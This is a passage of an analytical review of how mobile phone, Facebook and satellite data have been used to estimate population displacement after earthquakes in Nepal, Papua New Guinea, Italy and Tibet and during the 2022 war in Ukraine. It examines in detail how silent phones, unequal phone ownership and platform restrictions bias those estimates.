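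Wilson and colleagues had matched their figures to the census only for the weeks before the earthquake. When they published, surveys to test their displacement estimates were still being planned.

The other counts from Nepal could not be used to test the phone estimates because they covered only people at displacement sites. IOM's *Nepal — Earthquake Displacement Report 1* (2015) counted 5,783 people at 53 sites in the valley between 2 and 7 May. IOM's *Displacement Tracking Matrix* (2015) reported that by 8 June its teams had assessed 409 sites in 15 districts, with 117,700 people. IOM defined a site as a place where at least five families had gathered under temporary shelter, so someone staying with a cousin in the south was counted in the phone data but not in the site data, and a family camping outside its ruined house might be counted in neither.

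IDMC's *Nepal* (2016), a report by the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre in Geneva, put the number of displaced people at 2.6 million and found that most of them stayed near their damaged homes, at least at first. If so, fewer than 1.3 million can have gone further, yet Flowminder estimated that 1.8 million more people than normal had left their home districts. Both figures can be right only if many of the people who left were not displaced by IDMC's definition, for example because they had gone to help relatives. The notes to HDX's *Population movements after the nepal Earthquake v5 up to 19th Aug 2015* (2015), the version of the data on the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange, confirm that the arrivals in each district include people who had fled, people returning home and Nepalese relief workers.

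Like the Haiti study, the Nepal analysis kept only phones used before and after the earthquake, in this case in all three periods. That excluded anyone who had no electricity or no working tower throughout the focal week. Even in normal times, only about half of users called at least every second day. The estimate of 390,000 therefore rests on the assumption that people who went silent moved in the same way as people who kept calling. The researchers also estimated that almost half of the displaced were still away in early May and no more than 15% in any district by late July. Phones kept disappearing from the data over those months, and the researchers again assumed that the missing owners were as likely to be away as the rest.

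The maps of return by village area show places with no coverage or too little data in grey. Many of these places are in the mountains, where few people live.

### Papua New Guinea: phones against site surveys

The magnitude 7.5 earthquake that struck the highlands of Papua New Guinea on 26 February 2018 did the most damage in Hela and Southern Highlands provinces. Digicel had 94% of the country's mobile subscribers, but only about 54% of people had a mobile subscription. Prahara, Zahara and colleagues, in *Comparing population displacement estimates from mobile network data and other sources*, used Digicel's call records from the four weeks before and after the earthquake. They knew of no earlier research comparing phone estimates of displacement with surveys, although the 2010 Haiti study had included one such comparison.

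The researchers first checked whether phones were distributed like the population. They ranked local level government areas, the administrative units below the district, by the density of Digicel subscribers before the earthquake and by population density in the 2011 census. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.72. Tau is the share of pairs of areas that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.72 means that the rankings agree on 86% of pairs and disagree on 14%.

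The correlation is strong, though the census was seven years old. Stakeholders in the country doubted the quality of the census, so the researchers did not scale their phone counts up to the whole population.

After the earthquake, the researchers recorded each phone's last tower of the day and counted its owner as displaced if that was not the home tower. They first removed people who travelled more than 15 kilometres a day on average in normal times, because these were probably commuters. On days when a phone was silent, they assumed it was still at its last known location.

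For comparison, the researchers used IOM's DTM assessments of 38 sites, for which field staff interviewed councillors, village leaders, teachers and health workers between 10 and 27 March. They matched each site to the tower that covered it and compared IOM's count of displaced households with the number of displaced subscribers on the same date. They also compared totals for whole local areas. Some places had many more displaced subscribers than households, while others had many more households than subscribers, and they found "no consistent proportionality" between the two.

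### Why the counts disagreed

Prahara and colleagues offered several explanations. Their phone data covered only people whose homes were in Hela and Southern Highlands, while IOM counted displaced people from anywhere. They were also comparing households with SIM cards, and one family may have several cards while another has none. They thought the surveys were partly responsible too, because site assessments find people in visible shelters more easily than people staying with host families. The phone data seemed to support this, since more displaced subscribers were in local areas without a surveyed site than in areas with one. If so, the surveys missed most displaced Digicel users. The researchers left open whether those users were typical of all displaced people.

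A simpler explanation is that the two sources may have been counting largely different people. Of the 42,577 displaced people in IOM's count, 36,317, or about 85%, were in what it called affected communities, where people were still living in their own community even if they had lost their house. Many of them would never have left the range of their home tower, so they were not displaced by the phone method's definition. If the two groups were largely different, there is no reason to expect the numbers to rise and fall together, even if both were accurate.

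The phone method also had errors that could produce the same result. Calls rerouted from broken towers could make people who had stayed at home look displaced, as may have happened in Haiti in 2021. The rule for silent phones makes some displaced people look as if they had stayed at home. For example, a woman who called from home on the day of the earthquake and then walked to a camp without coverage would be counted at home until 27 March. Many of the places that need surveying are remote, so such cases could be common at the sites IOM visited.

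For these reasons, the comparison cannot establish which source was wrong. The researchers suggested that future site surveys ask about phone ownership, which would at least show how many people in each camp a phone count could include. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 70 humanitarian uses for the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA, likewise concluded that phone data are strongest when combined with other evidence. In Papua New Guinea, though, combining the sources only revealed that they disagreed.

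### What agreement before a crisis can show

The strong correlation with the census did not predict this result, and there was no reason to expect it to, because Kendall's tau depends only on how the areas rank. If half the phones in every area had stopped working, the ranking would not have changed and tau would still have been 0.72. Losses that varied between areas would also change it little, because a town can be many times as dense as a mountain district and would still rank well above it after losing a third of its phones. If tau had been recalculated in March 2018, it might have been almost as high as before, even with thousands of people missing from the count.

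Comparing the change in the number of phones with the change in the number of people would have been a more informative test, but it requires a reliable population count from after the disaster, which nobody has.

In the month after the earthquake, the number of active subscribers from the two provinces fell by about 17%. If the researchers counted activity anywhere on the network, as their description suggests, moves to other parts of the country cannot explain the fall, because Digicel would have recorded those people there. The inactive phones were lost, broken, uncharged or out of range, or their owners had died or changed SIM cards. Some of this happens every month, so without a figure for an ordinary month it is unclear how much of the 17% the earthquake caused.

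A phone survey could not fill this gap. For WFP's *Earthquake Emergency Assessment Report* (2018), Digicel operators interviewed 1,534 households in the affected area between 22 March and 12 April, and 14% of them had been displaced. But WFP drew its sample from subscribers who had been active in the previous ten days, which excluded people with dead phones. It obtained no data from seven local areas because of limited network connectivity. Only 23% of respondents were women. Although the respondents had working phones, 48% reported that their community had no electricity.

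Towers can also go offline without a disaster. GSMA (2022) described how the Iowara camp, in Papua New Guinea's Western Province, lost its connection for six days because of difficulties delivering fuel to the tower. Digicel was the only operator there. An analyst watching the company's records would have seen the count for the camp drop to zero and, without knowing about the fuel problem, might have concluded that everybody had left.

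### Four ways to treat a silent phone

Prahara and colleagues calculated each tower's share of all subscribers on the network and plotted it against distance from the epicentre. Before the earthquake, distance made almost no difference. Afterwards, the towers closest to the epicentre had lost the most. The researchers treated this as a measure of the earthquake's impact on communities, not of how many people had left.

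They took a rise in a tower's share as a sign that displaced people might have arrived nearby. This is riskier because the towers' shares are linked. When towers near the epicentre lose phones, the total shrinks, and every other tower's share rises even if nobody has moved there.

Giardini, Hadjidimitriou and colleagues (2023) read phone data the opposite way in *Using mobile phone data to map evacuation and displacement*, a study of the earthquakes that struck central Italy from August 2016 to January 2017. They had phone totals for 663 municipalities from TIM, the country's largest operator, but no data on individual phones. They trained a model on data from before the first earthquake to forecast how many phones each municipality would have had without it, given the hour, the day and the time of year. They treated the average percentage gap between the real count and the forecast as the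 change in population. In Accumoli, one of the worst-hit towns, the real count was 50% below the forecast. The average gap was −6.5% across the 140 municipalities in the official disaster zone and −1.5% outside it.

Before the earthquakes, TIM's night-time phone counts matched the official number of residents very closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). But changes in the phone counts had almost no relationship to changes in the number of official residents. Giardini and colleagues blamed the official figures, probably rightly, because people who flee an earthquake don't promptly register a new address. Still, the only available check on the estimated population change failed, and the close match before the earthquakes doesn't show that those estimates were accurate.

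They did not test whether damage to the network had caused part of the fall. As evidence, they noted that the gap was larger closer to the epicentre and where there were more requests for rebuilding money, but broken towers and power cuts would follow the same pattern. This objection is weaker for the second half of their data, from April to October 2017, because months had passed since the last big shock and TIM had had time to repair its network. A municipality still well below its forecast by then had probably lost residents.

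TIM's privacy rule creates another problem. TIM divided the land into squares 150 metres wide and set the count to zero in any square with fewer than about four phones. If a village has ten squares with five phones in each, and two phones leave every square, thirty phones remain, but the village's count falls from 50 to 0 because every square is below the limit. Giardini and colleagues added the squares up into municipalities and expected this to reduce the bias, but the totals still leave out the phones in squares set to zero. The effect would be greatest in scattered mountain hamlets, where much of the region's population lives.

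On 7 January 2025, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet, killing 126 people. In *Dynamic Population Distribution and Perceived Impact Area*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted location reports from phone apps in squares of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres and compared each count with the square's average over the two hours before the earthquake. Within 50 kilometres of the epicentre, the counts fell in the first half hour. Further away, they jumped as people checked the news and contacted their families.

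Li, Xia and colleagues listed power cuts, failed towers and population movement as possible causes of the fall, and wrote that people might be trapped in the darkest areas on their map. They advised sending rescue teams or drones to these "signal attenuation zones" first. Their conclusions inconsistently describe the same fall as evidence of evacuation, but their practical advice is to treat a quiet area as one where many people may need help.

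Their map matched the zone of severe shaking well in the towns but poorly in the thinly populated mountains, where there were few phones to begin with. The baseline, an average over the previous two hours, was also a little too low. The earthquake struck at 9:05, six minutes after sunrise, and activity had been rising since about 8:30, so the average was below the normal count for 9:30. This exaggerated the jumps and understated the falls.

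Each of these rules would give a different result for the same place. Suppose a district had 1,000 phones before an earthquake. A week later, 500 of them connect from inside the district, 200 connect from elsewhere, and 300 do not connect.

| Team | Treatment of the 300 silent phones | Share of phones still in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Nepal | Drop them | 500 of 700, or 71% |
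| Prahara and colleagues, Papua New Guinea | Leave them at their last location, here the district | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Giardini and colleagues, Italy | Count them as departed | 500 of 1,000, or 50% |
| Li, Xia and colleagues, Tibet | Treat the fall as a warning and send someone to look | No estimate |

The true share could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the rule chosen determines the answer before anyone has looked at the district.

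The time since an earthquake can help in choosing between the rules. Half an hour after the Dingri earthquake, few people could have driven out of a zone 50 kilometres in radius, so most of the fall in the phone count must have come from phones and networks failing. Nine months after the first Italian earthquake, with the power back and the towers repaired, a missing phone more probably meant that a resident was absent. The Nepal and Papua New Guinea estimates covered the weeks in between, when people were still leaving and returning and operators were repairing towers, so a fall in the count could easily have come from either departures or network damage.

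## Kenya and Haiti: who is missing from phone data

A phone count misses people who have no phone, as well as people whose batteries are dead or whose local towers are broken. The scaling factor makes up for people without phones only if they leave or stay in the same proportions as people with phones. In Haiti, Flowminder surveyed phone users in 2023 to correct its own estimates. In Kenya, researchers compared a large survey with call records and concluded that unequal phone ownership had little effect on estimates of ordinary travel. But a bias that barely changes an estimate of average travel can still make a count miss most of the people who stay when everyone else leaves.

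### Owners, borrowers and everyone else

*Heterogeneous Mobile Phone Ownership and Usage Patterns in Kenya* (Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues, 2012) analyses a 2009 survey of 32,748 people aged 16 and over in 646 communities. The survey was about household finances, but interviewers also asked who owned a phone, who borrowed one and what they spent on airtime. About 44% of respondents owned a phone, while 85% used one. Most borrowers used a friend's or relative's phone, and 39% used the phone of someone in their own household.

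Phone owners earned 16,400 shillings a month on average (about $220), borrowers 6,500, and people who used no phone 6,100. Women made up 65% of borrowers and 81% of people who used no phone. Even so, 20% of people in the lowest income bracket owned a phone, and every region and group had some owners. Wesolowski and colleagues concluded that phone data would not miss entire sections of society and that researchers might be able to adjust for the skew.

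Phone ownership ranged from 84% in Nairobi to 9% in Marsabit, a poor and thinly populated district in the north. An analyst who applied the national rate to both would estimate Marsabit's adult population at about a fifth of its true size and Nairobi's at nearly twice its true size. A separate scaling factor for each district corrects this, but it doesn't account for differences in ownership among people within a district.

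Phone borrowing causes an error that no count of phones can reveal. If a phone's owner flees with it and the four neighbours who borrowed it stay, applying the scaling factor removes the neighbours from the population estimate too.

Phone ownership has risen in many places since 2009, but gaps remain. In Bangladesh in 2017, women were 32% less likely than men to own a phone, according to *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread*. *Adjusting mobile phone data to account for children's travel* reports ownership of 69% in Choma and 79% in Ndola, two Zambian districts, with only small differences by age. In the Namibian communities studied in *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare*, ownership was so low that phone data would have missed most of the destinations people reported travelling to. Evidence on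 phone ownership among disabled people is lacking. Wesolowski and colleagues compared owners by age, sex, education, literacy and income but not by disability, and Flowminder did not list disability among the topics of its Haitian survey.

As phone ownership rises, fewer people are missing from the data, but those still missing are not typical of the population. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) reports that about 91% of American adults own a smartphone, and that owners are still more likely to be young, wealthy and college-educated.

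### What "robust" meant

In 2013 the same Kenyan team matched regional survey data on income, phone ownership and airtime spending with a year of call records from nearly 15 million people. They concluded that the large differences in phone ownership had surprisingly little effect on estimates of how much people travel.

Later authors have summarised this result differently. Prahara and colleagues cite it as confirming that phone data used alone overestimate mobility, and as showing that survey data can reduce the error. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data* cites it both for the robustness of phone-based estimates and for their overestimation of mobility. These summaries are compatible because the overestimate may be small. Averages taken from phones are too high because people with more money travel more and are more likely to own a phone.

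*Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data* argues that, in a model of influenza, a uniform overestimate might make outbreaks in different towns look too closely synchronised but would probably not change the order in which the disease reached them. In a judgement that an area is empty, however, the people left out of the average matter most.

Suppose 5% of a district's people never travel and have no phones. Leaving them out raises the estimated number of trips per person by about 5%, so researchers studying ordinary travel could fairly call their estimate robust. But if everyone else then flees, the phone data leave out everyone who is still there. The Kenyan result therefore does not support a claim that phone data can show who has stayed.

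### Flowminder's survey of phone users

Flowminder surveyed Haitians by phone to learn how many SIM cards they use, how often they share them, and whether the home locations it infers from call records are right. According to its *Haiti Mobile Phone Survey 2023 Methodology Report*, interviewers called 23,813 randomly generated numbers between 26 September and 18 November 2023. They completed 3,402 interviews, fewer than half of the 7,300 planned, mainly because they could reach so few people. The response rate was 19%.

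Respondents had to be at least 15, live in Haiti and be the main user of the SIM card. That excluded children under 15, people who borrow a phone and people who never use one. Another 8,985 calls went unanswered, including calls that did not connect and calls to phones that were switched off, so Flowminder learned least about people whose phones are often off or out of range. It weighted the results to adjust for differences in sampling and response between the two operators' customers, but not for age, sex or wealth. The stated standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points covers only random sampling error.

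The answers feed into the monthly estimates described in Flowminder's *Indicators and metrics* (2026), together with data from humanitarian needs surveys in 2022 and 2024. For each pair of communal sections, Flowminder counts the SIM cards whose home location changed from one to the other and converts them into people:

people moving from A to B = SIM cards moving from A to B ÷ SIM cards per user × (1 ÷ population coverage)^a

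Population coverage is the share of the population that the call records represent, and an exponent *a* below 1 weakens the correction for it. Suppose 300 SIM cards move, users have 1.25 cards each on average, and coverage is 25%. The estimate is 960 people if *a* is 1 and 480 if *a* is 0.5. The choice of exponent can affect the estimate as much as the survey answers do.

Flowminder then adds arrivals to the previous month's population and subtracts departures, starting from official figures for January 2020. It does not count the phones resident in each section, so a phone that goes silent is not recorded as a departure. This is much safer than treating every missing phone as a person who has left. But the correction for coverage still uses phone users' moves to estimate everyone else's, so if people without phones stay behind, the estimate will show too many departures.

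The estimates also leave out 177 of Haiti's 570 communal sections, 167 because they had no usable data in any month and 10 because coverage was below 1%. Flowminder withheld the figures for October and November 2022 because large-scale network outages had probably distorted them. It assigns a subscriber a home location only if they make or receive calls in at least three separate weeks of the month.

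Flowminder also publishes daily estimates of how many people are present in each section, but it recommends them mainly for training and trials. It has not corrected them, because it has no survey data on how daily movement differs between Digicel's subscribers, other phone users and people without phones. Presence seems to fall almost everywhere on Sundays, when people make fewer calls. Someone who needs to know whether a place is empty today would need these uncorrected daily estimates.

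### Who stays, and who has a phone

Old age, disability, poverty and caring for others can each make it harder to leave a dangerous place. If they also make people less likely to have a phone, those who stay behind will be less likely to have one than the population as a whole, even when the network works perfectly. Research on ordinary travel supports part of this argument.

In surveys analysed by Hosner and colleagues, phone users were more likely than non-users to have ever moved home within their country. The figures were 51% against 38% in Haiti, 51% against 35% in Ghana, and 43% against 40% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This may matter in an emergency because people tend to flee to places where they know someone. Prahara and colleagues cite research on Haiti's 2010 earthquake which found that people leaving Port-au-Prince mostly went where they had strong social ties. Someone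 who has always lived in one village may have fewer relatives elsewhere to take them in.

People without phones also travel less far. In Choma, 84% of trips by non-owners stayed within the district, compared with 56% of trips by owners, and the gap in Ndola was almost the same. *Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics*, a study using Bangladeshi phone data, concludes that the share of people who stay put is probably higher than call records suggest, partly because the records rarely include children.

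The evidence on carers is weaker. In Ndola, adults who looked after children were less likely to travel than other adults, but the samples were small, and carers were about as likely as anyone else to own a phone. In Choma, phone owners were less likely than non-owners to take children with them on trips (22% against 35%), though the difference could be due to chance. If the same thing happened in an evacuation, a father might leave with the family's only phone while his wife and children stayed. The scaling factor would then count the whole family as gone.

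The problem may be smaller than these studies suggest. Many people without phones live with someone who has one, and if whole households leave together, the owner's phone represents the rest of the family well. People may also move differently in an evacuation than in ordinary life. Someone who rarely leaves the village may flee when the shelling starts, while a phone owner stays to guard the house. None of these studies followed people through an evacuation, so they give reason to expect that those who stay have fewer phones but cannot show how many fewer.

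### One factor for everybody

A single scaling factor counts every phone in an area as the same number of people, whoever owns it. Suppose 1,000 of a district's 10,000 people are over 70, and they own 100 of its 3,800 phones. Each phone in the district represents 2.6 people on average, but each phone owned by someone over 70 represents ten people over 70. If everyone under 70 leaves and everyone over 70 stays, applying the district's factor to the remaining 100 phones gives an estimate of about 260 people. A separate factor for people over 70 would give the correct estimate of 1,000.

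In this method, correction by group, the analyst counts the phones in each group, multiplies each count by that group's own factor, and adds up the results. Even in this simple case, it works only if the analyst knows which phones belong to older people, and if older people with phones leave at the same rate as those without. If 80 of the 100 phone owners over 70 have children in the city who come to fetch them, and nobody else over 70 leaves, 920 older people remain, but their 20 phones give an estimate of 200.

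There is evidence against the assumption that owners and non-owners in the same group behave alike. Hosner and colleagues tested 15 measures of mobility and found that phone use still had a significant effect on 12 of them after controlling for region and for social and demographic differences. The bias in Ghana was also larger for small areas. Phone-based measures ranged from 1 percentage point too low to 18 too high across its 16 regions, and from 6 too low to 31 too high across 177 districts. Commanders and aid workers usually need answers about areas smaller than a region.

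### What a correction by group needs

*Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (Ferres and Gauvin, 2026) uses unusually good data for such a correction, one operator's call records for Santiago, Chile, from 2016. The country had 127 subscriptions for every 100 people that year, so almost everyone could have a phone, but this operator's callers were not typical of the population. The richest of five groups made up 31% of the population but only 14% of the users in the data.

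The researchers modelled how far users ranged from the centre of their movements for each combination of district, income group and sex, then weighted each combination by its census population. The average distance fell from 24.2 to 20.2 kilometres, or 17%. Correcting for missing rich people cannot explain all of that fall. The richest group had the longest average distance in the raw data, 27.4 kilometres, so giving it more weight should have raised the result, and 20.2 is lower than the raw average of any group. Some of the change probably came from reweighting the districts, and some from averaging the logarithms of the distances, which reduces the influence of people who travel very far.

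The correction relied on the operator's label for each user's income group, derived from salary information. In countries where most people prepay, operators may know very little about their customers. Ferres and Gauvin found that a version using only geography still captured much of the bias, which is encouraging for places without such labels. The geographic version works because rich and poor people in Santiago tend to live in different districts. Old and young people often live in the same house, so a neighbourhood is a poor guide to a phone owner's age and an even worse guide to whether they can walk.

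Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, criticise factors that treat the devices observed in an area as representative of its residents. They weight each phone user by demographic group and by the kind of day the user has, such as a day mostly at home, to match both the census and a national survey of how Americans spend their time. In three American metropolitan areas, this reduced the gap between the phone data and the survey by about 10% on average. To do the same for an evacuation, researchers would need a survey of who in each demographic group left and who stayed.

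Borrowing a correction from another place or dataset is risky. In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared Facebook's user counts and a dataset pooled from many apps with the census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook covered the population fairly evenly, while the pooled data favoured large, wealthy and well-connected places. They also found that neighbouring municipalities had similar errors, which could help analysts estimate the bias where no recent census exists. Den Nijs and colleagues found that poverty was associated with fewer data points per person in all ten American cities they studied, but that a model of the bias built for one city often worked poorly in another. They also warned that discarding phones with few data points, a common practice, may remove some groups more than others.

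All these methods need some phones from every group. *Complete Trip* (2026), which describes an American travel dataset, states that weighting cannot fully compensate for people who generate no observations. This problem can easily arise in an evacuated area. If the last ten people in a village have no phone, the count for every group is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. To count such people, interviewers would have to go to the village and find those who stayed.

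## Ukraine 2022: Facebook counts and regions that dropped to zero

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, aid agencies could not send interviewers to find the people who had stayed, because many areas were too dangerous and a moratorium stopped primary data collection inside the country during the first weeks. *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) estimated the daily population of each region (oblast) from the number of people using Facebook there. The researchers shared the results with the UN within weeks. Their national total was close to that of a telephone survey, but in two eastern regions the Facebook count fell to zero while people were still living there.

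### From Facebook users to people

Every day from 25 February to 1 July, the team used Facebook's advertising tool to collect the number of daily active users in each region, by sex and five-year age group. The tool did not cover Crimea or Sevastopol. Meta works out each user's recent location from device data such as GPS and internet addresses.

The team first calculated a baseline penetration rate for every combination of region, age group and sex. It divided the number of Facebook users on 25 February by the pre-war population, which came from projections for 2020 based on a 2001 census. It then divided each later count by that rate.

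The baseline came from a single day after the invasion had begun. Facebook's tool provides no past figures, so the team could not use figures from January. People who fled Kyiv on 24 February may already have been missing from the baseline, which would make the city's penetration rate too low and its later population estimates too high.

The next step rescaled every estimate so that the national total allowed for the refugees who had crossed the border:

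corrected estimate = first estimate × (pre-war population − net refugees) ÷ (sum of all first estimates)

If the first estimates add up to 36 million but 40 million people should be in the country, the team raises every estimate by 11%. The team assumed that Facebook penetration had changed equally in every region, age group and sex, even though war damages networks unevenly. It had no alternative, because the border counts did not include refugees' ages or home regions.

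Facebook does not allow users under 13 and has few Ukrainian users under 20, so the team inferred the number of people under 20 from the number of women aged 20 to 49. Suppose a region had 200,000 women of that age and 220,000 people under 20 before the war. If the estimate is now 100,000 women, the method adds 110,000 people under 20. This assumes that women with children leave at the same rate as women without them.

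By 14 March, the estimates showed 5.3 million people displaced from their home regions. Kyiv city had lost nearly two-thirds of its population, and the regions of Kyiv, Kharkiv and Chernihiv had each lost more than a third. Women and children were more likely to have left these places than men and people over 60. The number of displaced people then moved between 5 and 6 million. It fell by more than 480,000 around Orthodox Easter in late April, which matched news reports of people going home for the holiday, and peaked at 6.2 million on 21 June.

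The team calculated the 5.3 million by adding up the losses of every region whose population had fallen. This leaves out people who moved within their region, and it lets arrivals in a region cancel out departures. Under the paper's equations, the total also includes refugees, although the paper describes it as internal displacement. The corrected estimates add up to the pre-war population minus everyone who has gone abroad, so each refugee appears as a loss somewhere. About 3 million people had left Ukraine by mid-March, so the regions that gained people can have gained only about 2.3 million in total.

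### The check against a telephone survey

The main check came from IOM's *Ukraine Internal Displacement Report* (2022). Between 9 and 16 March, interviewers called random phone numbers and spoke to 2,000 adults in Ukraine. They found that 6.48 million people, or 14.7% of the population, were displaced within the country.

The UN replaced its estimate of about 1.6 million with IOM's figure. Leasure and colleagues wrote that their estimates agreed with IOM's at the national level and helped to build confidence in the revision. *Update on IDP Figures in Ukraine* (2022), by the Protection Cluster, the group of agencies that had published the earlier estimate, does not mention Facebook. It attributes the increase to IOM having reached people in the north and east, where many had moved within the same city or region, while the earlier estimate had relied mostly on reports from the west and centre.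 The Facebook method cannot detect moves within a region, so it could not confirm the part of IOM's figure that mattered most to the revision.

The two totals also count different people. IOM's 6.48 million includes people who moved within their region and excludes refugees, while the Facebook total includes refugees and excludes people who moved within their region. A fairer comparison uses IOM's figures for where people came from and where they were staying, in five large groups of regions and Kyiv city. In those figures, the west and centre gained about 3.3 million people on balance. The comparable Facebook figure is about 2.3 million, though it should be the larger of the two because its regions are smaller and capture more moves. The gap widened afterwards, as IOM found 7.1 million displaced people in its second survey, which ended on 1 April, while the Facebook total stayed below 6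 million.

Random sampling error alone gives IOM's figure a range of roughly 5.8 to 7.2 million. IOM also appears to have multiplied its percentage by the pre-war population of about 44 million, which includes 3 million people who had left the country and whom the survey did not cover. Subtracting them lowers the estimate to about 6 million.

The survey could not validate the Facebook estimates for individual regions. IOM designed its sample to represent large groups of regions, and called its figures for single regions "only indicative". About 294 of the 2,000 respondents were displaced, and about 15 of those (5%) came from Donetsk region. Like the Facebook counts, the survey also missed people whose phones were dead.

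IOM's interviewers asked people what share of their neighbours had left, and the average answer from Kyiv city was 51%. People may guess badly, but if they were right, Facebook's estimate that nearly two-thirds of residents had left made the city look emptier than it was.

The survey is more useful for showing who stayed. Of the respondents who had not been displaced, 48% were over 50, compared with 22% of displaced respondents. Only 15% of those who stayed had a monthly household income above 20,000 hryvnias, compared with 44% of the displaced. They were also less likely to live with a child aged 5 to 18 (43% against 61%). These figures from an actual war support the argument that the people who remain differ from those who leave.

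The Facebook method corrects for age by using a separate penetration rate for each age group, but it has no income data, so it assumes that poor people without Facebook left at the same rate as richer users of their age. It probably also overestimated the number of children left in the places people had fled, because families with children were more likely to leave.

### Luhansk and Donetsk at zero

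On 12 March the number of Facebook users in Luhansk and Donetsk regions dropped to zero for every age group and both sexes. A naive calculation would have put the population at zero in two regions where about 6 million people had lived before the war.

The national correction would have made the error worse. Suppose the first estimates on 11 March put 5 million people in the two regions and 35 million elsewhere, and the correct national total is 40 million. The next day only the 35 million are counted, so the correction multiplies every other region's estimate by 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.14. An estimate of 1.2 million for Kyiv city becomes almost 1.4 million. The results would show 5 million people leaving the east in one day and settling across the rest of Ukraine, while the national total would still be 40 million.

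Leasure and colleagues did not believe the zeros. They assumed that the regions had lost phone, internet or electricity service, kept using the counts from 11 March, and marked the results for both regions as unreliable. They thought this was reasonable because the numbers had seemed to be levelling off, as they had in Kyiv and Kharkiv. They acknowledged missing whatever happened later, which included months of heavy fighting. An outdated count can be badly wrong, but it is much less dangerous than a zero for judging whether civilians are present.

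This error was easy to recognise because the drop was total and covered two whole regions. If half of the users had disappeared over a week, the result of the same calculation would have looked like a real evacuation.

The team's explanation for the zeros may also be wrong. In *Out-of-cycle changes* (2022), Meta told advertisers that from 25 February it would stop letting them target advertisements at places in Luhansk and Donetsk, to comply with American sanctions. Lorian (2022), an analyst at the Ukrainian civic group OPORA, reported in *Donbas Blocked or Another Facebook "Sin"* that political advertisements had disappeared from users' feeds in both regions from 26 February. When OPORA tried to place its own, Facebook replied that the location was not available, even for Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, which Ukraine still held. Advertisers could still target the occupied parts of Kherson and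 Zaporizhzhia regions.

A decision by Meta would explain better than damage to towers and power lines why the count stopped on the same day for every group in two entire regions. IOM's interviewers were also still reaching people by phone in parts of the east that week. However, Leasure and colleagues received counts for two weeks after the restriction began, and Meta's notice covers only the functions for creating advertisements, not those for measuring audiences. Meta may have extended the restriction to audience counts on 12 March, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

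An analyst who suspects that a power cut caused a zero can look for records of one. If Meta had switched off the counts instead, those records would show a working network, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the zero was real. Authorities can also block a service. *Russia-Backed Separatists In Ukraine's Donetsk Region Block Facebook, Instagram* reports that the separatist authorities in Donetsk did so on 11 May. This was too late to explain the March zeros, but it would have produced the same result in the areas they controlled.

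Satellite images do not depend on phones, but they can also produce false zeros. *Estimation of internal displacement in Ukraine from satellite-based car detections* (Rufener, Ofli and colleagues, 2024) compared the number of visible cars in Ukrainian cities with the number in 2019. One method assumed that the ratio of people to cars had stayed constant, so it estimated a population of zero wherever no cars were visible. It put the population of Mariupol, a besieged city in Donetsk region, more than 88% below its pre-war level in March 2022. The other method, which tends to overestimate population, put the loss at 30%. So about 12% to 70% of residents may still have been in the city. In Luhansk region the number of cars was 773% higher than before the war, which is not a plausible measure of residents.

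### Half a million people out of Kherson and back

Russian forces had occupied most of Kherson region by early March. On 11 May the occupation administration announced that it would ask to join Russia. The Facebook estimates showed that 528,000 people, 52% of the region's population, had left by 14 May and that 522,000 of them had returned by 17 May.

Leasure and colleagues interpreted this as an evacuation that Russian roadblocks had turned back, and cited it as an example of how well their system could detect events on the ground. But the estimates only register people who leave the region, so people stopped at a roadblock inside it would still have been counted there. Their explanation requires that half a million people crossed into neighbouring regions, were recorded there, and came back within three days, at about 174,000 a day.

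The Kherson estimates rose and fell in much the same way for all ages and both sexes, which also suggests a technical fault. When people fled Kyiv, the number of women and children fell more than the number of men and older people.

Network records show two major outages that spring, but none at the time of the apparent evacuation. *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan* (Madory, 2022), from the network monitoring company Kentik, reports that internet service in the city of Kherson failed on the afternoon of 30 April and was back to normal by the end of 4 May. *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* (Tomé and Belson, 2022) reports the same outage in the traffic of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Service then continued over Ukrainian networks until 30 May, when it failed again. Within days, every provider in the city was either offline or connected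 through Crimea.

The outages may have affected Facebook's counts after a delay. Leasure and colleagues had seen the counts lag behind internet outages in other countries by up to a week. The delay in Kherson would have to be longer, since the apparent evacuation in May came about 11 days after the first outage began, and a second, in which 583,000 people seemed to leave between 9 and 15 June, started 10 days after the second outage. The similar gaps suggest a connection, but two events are weak evidence. The estimates also rose sharply in early June, just after the second outage, and neither an outage nor an evacuation explains that.

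A block on Facebook could also have caused the June fall. Once Kherson's traffic ran through Russian networks, Russia could block services there, and Lorian notes that it was trying to cut off Facebook in the occupied territories. People could therefore have disappeared from the counts without leaving home. Leasure and colleagues linked the fall to a Ukrainian offensive, which may well have driven some people out, but the counts can't be used to separate people who left from people who lost access to Facebook.

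An IOM survey could not settle the question either. It interviewed 2,001 people across the country between 17 and 23 May, starting on the day the Facebook estimate recovered. Fewer than 50 of them would have come from a region with about 2% of Ukraine's population. On 14 May, someone using the Facebook estimates would have thought that half of Kherson region had emptied, with no sign in the data that the figure was about to reverse.

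### Estimates from GPS

Later researchers used GPS locations from smartphone apps, which can show individual phones moving between regions. They checked their results mainly against the Facebook estimates and IOM's surveys, so agreement with those sources is not independent validation.

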